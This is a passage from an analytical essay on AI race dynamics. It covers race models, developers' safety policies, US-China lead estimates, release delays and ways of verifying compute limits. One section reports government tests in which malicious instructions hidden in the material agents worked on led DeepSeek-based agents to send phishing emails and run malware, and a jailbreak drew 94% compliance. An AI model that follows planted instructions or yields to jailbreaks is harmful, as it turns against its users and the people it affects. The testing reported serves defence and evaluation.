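D is the lead over the nearest rival, whatever that rival's nationality. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index and 12 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic can't use its lead over Moonshot to take precautions if OpenAI would overtake it in the meantime. In this model, a national lead improves safety only if the country's own companies stop racing each other.

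### More teams and more information

The model also shows what happens when teams know less about one another. The table below gives results from the paper's formulas for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2, so the largest possible gap between two teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.4 | 5 teams, e = 0.4 |
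|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 16% | 36% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% | 19% | 39% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When information is public, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. When teams have no information, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

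Surprisingly, information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of safety. Once they can compare themselves, closely matched teams drop most of their precautions. Extra caution by teams with a big lead can't make up for this, because a team can't be more than completely safe. There are exceptions, such as when capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5. Two teams with enmity of 0.4 then face a 59% risk when all capabilities are public and a 76% risk when each team knows only its own.

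The result about information depends on how the race is won. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, even by a narrow margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also looked at races where a small lead only improves the odds of winning. They found that races are less risky when information is public than when it is private, unless the race is highly decisive. The present AI market doesn't look decisive, since a lead of a point or two on an index hasn't driven any developer out of the market, but a race to automate AI research might be.

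### When a longer lead or safer technology doesn't help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The payoff is −1 for both states if there is a disaster, −e for a state that loses, and 0 for a state that wins. The state that is behind can still win if it deploys early and gets lucky.

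Under the D/e rule, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. In this model, the effect of a longer lead depends on the laggard. A laggard with little chance of winning waits until it knows more, but one that hates losing and has technology that might be good enough deploys at once without understanding the risks. If that second kind of laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful system more safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore concludes that catching up lowers the shared risk when the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, but raises it when hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak.

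China fits half of the description of a dangerous laggard, because its best AI models are about six months behind and good enough for serious use. The theoretical model's prediction also depends on whether China's leaders would regard an American victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe, which is much harder to tell.

There is some evidence that people behave like the laggard in this model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so unsafe choices could spread from one player to the other. A laboratory game is weak evidence about a company's board or a government, but the finding suggests that risk-taking in a race isn't only a matter of personality.

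In the model, safer technology can also increase the risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states can hold back from deploying it. Once safety research lowers that risk below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Reducing the most powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the risk of each attempt from 5% to 16%.

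Safety improvements can lead people to take more risk, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes. This is called risk compensation. An AI company could do the same by using a better misuse filter to justify releasing a stronger model. The effect stops once both states are deploying their most powerful models, and every further safety improvement then reduces the total risk.

Reducing enmity never increases the risk in this model, but changing the size of the gap can. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies one way for rivals to avoid a race, in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in return. When the rewards for winning are high, whether such a pact can work depends on the size of the gap.

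### Would companies slow down by themselves?

A shared danger can also give rivals a reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when it is high enough, only mutual restraint lasts.

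How high is high enough? In the model, both companies do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing together if:

yearly disaster rate from racing ≥ (1 − g) × profit growth from racing

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed. Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow at 40% a year and g is 0.5. Holding back costs them 20 percentage points of growth, so it pays only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 20% a year. Companies that cared only about profit would therefore keep racing at risks that most people would find appalling. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about the losses to everyone else.

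Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built. If a model stays in-house for months, its developer can build a larger lead before a rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that secrecy makes restraint easier, but in their model each team makes only one decision, so it can't punish a rival for speeding up. Real developers make these decisions repeatedly, and the American leaders often delay releases, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's result more relevant.

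Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

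The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research. Impatience and indifference to other companies' losses explain only about a tenth of the pressure needed to make them go that fast, and he attributed the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. His finding that the contest matters most therefore follows partly from his assumptions, and it depends on how fast one thinks companies would go without rivals.

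The comparison between one careful company and a common rule is probably more useful than the percentages. When one company in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so total risk falls much less than it would if every company followed the rule.

Gan also found that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Chinese open-weight releases fall far short of this because they come after a delay and omit some of the research behind the model, and because the American leaders don't reciprocate.

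### What developers promise about their rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and the company couldn't be sure of keeping it safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

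Anthropic did keep some commitments that depend on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists them by situation. They leave open the case in the last row below.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
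| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment to delay |

The first commitment is close to the D/e rule, since Anthropic promises more caution when it has a larger lead. The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, where that rule predicts the least safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations outside the table, but that leaves the decision to the company.

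The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research had doubled the pace of AI progress. So a significant lead today wouldn't by itself oblige the company to slow down.

OpenAI and Google have comparable clauses. OpenAI reserved the right, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google warned in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

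These clauses make one company's safety depend on everyone else's. They can improve safety, as Anthropic's second commitment would if all its competitors were careful. But a single careless release could give several companies a reason to relax their standards, and OpenAI's clause applies whatever country the careless developer comes from.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace, and loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable but also convenient, because any company in a race can make it. Anthropic conceded that the situation hadn't yet arisen. The change therefore shows that competition weakened a promise, not that it had already led Anthropic to release something it would otherwise have held back.

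Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company without rivals would have had some of that incentive too.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company could always revise it, and that the old text allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counters that people relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. This matters in a race because mutual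 restraint depends on rivals believing each other.

### A race to the top?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that competition pushes companies to cut corners, but argues that it can also push them to act more responsibly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

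This account comes from someone with an interest in believing it, but it has some outside support. Zvi, a critic of the 2026 policy, credits Anthropic's first version with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks. California and New York later wrote the idea into law. However, publishing a framework is a much smaller burden for a company than delaying a model, so this success is weak evidence of what happens when the burden of safety is large.

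Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic took a more costly step on 30 November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Simple race models don't predict that a company would do this when its closest rival is one point behind.

The pause may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, though. Its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have seen caution as good for the business or taken the announcement as a sign that the unreleased model was very strong. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair, because AI safety advocates were increasingly criticizing it.

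Companies can keep advancing their AI while they pause releases, and in Gan's model the danger comes from how fast they advance and how capable their systems are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building a system and releasing it makes it harder for rivals to check whether a company is showing restraint. A release pause therefore does more to prevent misuse by customers than to limit a race in internal development, unless outsiders can see what the company is still training.

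According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic said in a roadmap of 19 October that rules against dangerous releases may also need to address the pace of research, and it planned to produce a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027.

### How safety practice differs between countries

The clearest test results compare DeepSeek with American developers. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those based on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's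 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%.

CAISI isn't a neutral tester, it tested only one Chinese company, and the models are more than a year old. But a gap between 94% and 8% is too big for the choice of questions to explain, and in 2026 Kimi K3's safeguards still didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

The AI Safety Index gives a broader picture. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. These were the grades in the December 2025 edition:

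| Developer | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The three highest-graded developers are American or American-owned, but xAI and Meta got the same grade as Z.ai and DeepSeek. The grades rely partly on what companies publish about themselves, so they reflect disclosure as well as safety. They can also change quickly. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received an F in July 2025.

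Chinese developers face more binding rules than one might expect from their low grades, but the rules address different risks. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 standard, developers test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. The risks on the official list are mainly political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights. The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

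This helps explain how a Chinese model can be strict about politics but easy to jailbreak for crime. China's work on catastrophic risk is mostly voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that models shouldn't cross.

In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. He expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

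The European Union has the strictest AI law of the three, although it has the fewest frontier developers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. But strict law doesn't always produce cautious models. For example, the French model Mistral Large 4 carries out cybersecurity tasks that the leading American models decline.

### Rivalry between states or between companies?

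Rivalry between companies best explains the weaker promises. Anthropic's policy refers to "competitors" and "other AI developers", and the ones close enough to overtake it are American, so this rivalry would still be a problem if China had no frontier models. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

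Rivalry between states has more influence on which policies people consider. Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The same concern makes it harder for any proposal for a slowdown to win support in Washington. China's shortage of chips, partly a result of American controls, could plausibly affect safety there too, because chips used for safety testing can't be used for catching up. But there is no good evidence of how Chinese developers make this choice.

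Neither kind of rivalry explains the grades very well. xAI and Meta face the same American and Chinese competitors as Anthropic, yet they scored much lower. Differences in leadership, experience and priorities seem to matter at least as much as competition.

Open weights are another cause that has little to do with nationality. A company that sells access through an API can monitor its customers and block suspicious requests. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without those checks or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so they would be easier to misuse even if their developers were as careful as Anthropic. Chinese companies chose openness partly to win users from better-known rivals, so competition may still be an indirect cause.

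The two kinds of rivalry should be easier to tell apart in 2027. If the new chip rule and the defences against distillation widen the gap with China, American companies will have more time for safety work. If they still keep the same pace, competition with China probably wasn't the main reason they were hurrying.

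## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

The United States could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would slow down too. Holding back releases should reduce its lead in underlying capability only slightly, while a long limit on computing power or automated research could eliminate it. An agreement with China would allow a longer slowdown, but the two governments have only just started talking about AI risks.

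### The lead as a budget

In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei argues for "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because if they slow by more, Chinese developers who haven't slowed will pull ahead. Qian quotes his conclusion that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to have room for pacing.

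On this view, the lead works like a budget. If American developers work at a fraction p of their normal pace for T months and China's pace doesn't change:

lead used up = (1 − p) × T

With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop completely for seven months, run at half speed for 14 months, or run at four-fifths speed for 35 months before losing its lead. Some proposals would require a much longer lead. The common speed rule in Gan's model stretches 18 months of progress over 69 months, which would use up 51 months of lead if only American companies followed it.

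### "Not going to be putting on brakes"

The Trump administration rejects slowing down whatever the size of the lead. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. At the APEC summit in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that the technology has "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.)

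Trump's estimate of the lead is longer than nearly all published estimates. If he is right, the United States could slow down more under Amodei's rule than Amodei would probably claim.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued more specifically that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a good reason to give defenders strong models early. But the leading American models refuse much of this defensive work for ordinary users, so a lead doesn't protect people automatically.

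Some American politicians want a slowdown regardless of China. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Amodei's budget assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present pace. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk argues that they couldn't. The writer compares them to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. This "drafting" includes distillation, other savings from following, and theft.

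According to this argument, China is six to seven months behind the United States now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The second figure relies on the Institute for Progress estimate of how much distillation helps. China gains the difference of about seven months from American progress, and it can't gain from progress that hasn't happened. The conclusion is that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

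ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown. One limits what developers can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. The other lets them keep building but makes them wait longer before releasing each model publicly.

### Limits on computing power and automated research

ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to substantially reduce the American lead but not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so the United States could give up half of its computing power and lose less than half of its lead.

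The formula from the section on Chinese developers shows roughly how much of its lead the United States would lose. The leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. Halving their computing power would cut the ratio to 8 and the expected lead to 9.8 months. The actual lead would also depend on how China catches up. If China halves the gap by following the American laboratories, it will have less to copy as the gap shrinks. If its engineers are instead four times as efficient, they will keep that advantage however close they get.

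| Computing power American laboratories keep | Ratio to Chinese laboratories | Lead if China halves the gap by following | Lead if China is four times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 3.3 months | none |

So the United States could give up half its laboratories' computing power and stay ahead in both cases. If it gave up three-quarters, it would stay ahead only if ChinaTalk is right about drafting.

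These figures are for a single cut, after which both sides grow as before. A freeze would reduce the lead much more. If American computing power stopped growing and China's doubled every year, the ratio would fall from 16 to 4 in two years and keep falling.

Limits on automated research are riskier still, because they affect the speed of progress. Suppose automation let Chinese researchers work three times as fast while American rules kept research at its present pace. Chinese developers would gain two months on the Americans every month, and a seven-month lead would last three and a half months. The Chinese developers would first need models that can do the research and enough chips to run them. But agentic coding is a large part of AI research, and ChinaTalk finds Chinese developers closest to the frontier in that area.

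### What a six-month release delay does

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and would normally release it in March, when Chinese developers would start collecting its answers. If a new rule delays the release until September, Chinese developers have to learn from older models for those six months, while the American company can use the new model to build the next one.

Two gaps therefore matter: how far China is behind the best released American model, and how far it is behind the best model that exists, released or not. The table assumes that American companies normally hold models for two months before releasing them and that China starts seven months behind the released ones. It then adds a six-month delay.

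| How much Chinese progress depends on American releases | Behind the best released model | Behind the best existing model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | 7 months | 9 months |
| Extra delay, no dependence | 1 month | 9 months |
| Extra delay, half dependent | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extra delay, fully dependent | 7 months | 15 months |

In this calculation, a delay never shrinks the gap with the best existing model, because it doesn't slow American development. ChinaTalk also expects delays to preserve the true gap, and perhaps widen it. The 15 months in the last row is about the upper limit, because ChinaTalk's estimate for a China that couldn't follow at all is about the same after adding the two months.

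Delaying a release gives testers more time and keeps dangerous abilities away from the public, but the safety benefit is limited because the company's internal models improve as fast as ever. For that reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count such a delay as pacing.

### What if followers need releases less, or secrets leak?

Chinese developers probably don't depend fully on American releases. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with a similar model within four months without seeing o1's full reasoning, perhaps because knowing that the approach worked was enough. Delaying a release would keep that knowledge from them only if companies also kept quiet about what their unreleased models could do, which would be hard to do while telling the public about risks.

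American defences against distillation also make a delay less useful for holding China back. If these defences work as well as Anthropic's early figures suggest, Chinese developers have already lost much of the benefit of distillation that a delay would take away.

The half-dependent row is therefore a safer guess than the last one, and it still leaves China further behind the best existing model than it is today. Trouble is more likely in the other column, which compares products on sale. With no dependence, Chinese products would be only a month behind American ones, and a delay of more than seven months would put them in front. American companies would lose sales revenue that they need to buy chips. ChinaTalk accepts this, but points out that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

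Leaks are a more serious objection. Someone who steals a finished model's weights has the model at once, whatever its release date. A delay makes theft more harmful, because the model remains a secret worth stealing for six more months, during which American customers can't use it to defend themselves. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users. Leaked methods do less damage, since a follower still has to train a model with them, but employees who change jobs can take them along without copying a file. A long delay therefore requires much better security than companies need for models they are about to sell.

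### Would any lead feel large enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Based on the policies they supported, she thinks their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not regulating.

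Her explanation is that people consider China's real or imagined advantages, as well as benchmarks, when they judge the lead. She examines six of these advantages. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and how widely people adopt AI). She thinks people who claim these advantages often mistake ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities.

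On talent, Qian points out that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Besides the usual point about missing chips, she notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so both countries train on largely the same internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training, the stage that uses the most text, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

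Two of her points are weaker than the rest. She notes that China has less electricity per person than the United States, but data centres need spare grid capacity, which per-person figures don't measure. She also describes talent as flowing only from China to the United States, but ten of the 100 researchers went back, and a growing share of graduates never leave China. These weaknesses don't undermine her main conclusion that none of the three inputs would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown of a few months.

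Wanting the largest possible lead is reasonable if each month of lead allows a month of caution. But nobody has said how many months safety work needs, so there is no lead at which the United States would have to start slowing down. If a proposal included a specific threshold, such as "test for six months once the lead reaches nine months", people could at least check whether it had been met.

### What is China racing towards?

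The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither document makes superintelligence a national goal.

China's AI laboratories are more ambitious than its government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most things people can. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The people who would build a Chinese frontier model therefore have much the same goal as OpenAI, but their government has other priorities and they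 have far fewer chips.

Chinese officials do warn about AI's risks. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That April, Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks. When he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

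However, concern about risk hasn't led to support for slowing down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that senior Chinese experts at a Hong Kong forum rejected American calls for a slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had renewed those calls in separate texts on 30 November. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development comes before everything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said AI had already begun to improve itself, but also preferred supervision to a slowdown.

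These comments come from advisers and academics, so they don't settle what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. But they do count against Trump's suggestion that China is eager for everyone to stop, and against the belief that it would copy an American slowdown out of goodwill. ChinaTalk's argument depends on Chinese developers having less to follow, not on goodwill.

### The US-China dialogue

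The United States and China held AI talks in September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the summit the governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a separate channel for dealing with AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

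The agreement left out most of the practical details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The governments also didn't fully agree on a name for the talks. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

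According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries share good ways of testing advanced models. He did not list slowing down as an aim.

The main result reported from Shenzhen is Bessent's statement that Trump and Xi agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry referred to human control of AI in general but named no military limits. The article also says that Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would go further, but for now it depends on one American official's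 account.

United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither side has announced a result. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In his Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required similar tests, American companies could delay releases without worrying that Chinese products would overtake theirs in the meantime.

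### What inspectors would have to check

A promise to delay releases is the easiest to check, because releases are public. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so foreign institutes can test them without permission, as British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But outsiders couldn't easily tell how long a company had held a model back unless it had to register the model when training ended.

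Limits on computing power need inspections. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* sets out one way to do them. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, developers would keep enough information to prove how they trained it, and governments would track who owns the chips. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. If a secret training run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching it is:

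1 − (1 − f)^n

For a run on 1% of the chips, checking 300 gives a 95% chance.

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands into China. DeepSeek needed only about 2,000 to train V3. A compute agreement would therefore have to begin with both countries declaring the chips they have, including those that Chinese companies weren't supposed to own.

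Limits on automated research would be even harder to check. A coding agent that improves a training method uses the same chips and much the same software as one that fixes a website. Inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on, which is what companies most want to keep secret.

The military understanding has no checks so far. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, or what counts as a major operation. An army could also change a weapon's software after an inspection.

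### What other countries could do

Inspectors would depend partly on other countries. Nearly all advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and much of their memory comes from South Korea, so those three governments could record new chips before they reach data centres. Malaysia, Singapore and Norway host computing power that Chinese companies rent, and could require data centres to report large customers.

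European regulators can also demand the same safety documents from American and Chinese developers, because the AI Act applies to any developer that offers models in the EU. A developer could respond by keeping its best model out of Europe, so the law is more useful for gathering information than for controlling the pace of development. Britain's AI Security Institute could test models under an agreement between the United States and China, although Beijing might object because the institute works so closely with its American counterpart.

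These countries may find neutrality the hardest thing to offer. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. The Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles when asked about it on 16 November, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China has its own proposal, a world AI cooperation organisation that Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. A country that joins only one of these arrangements will find it harder to persuade the other side to let its inspectors in.
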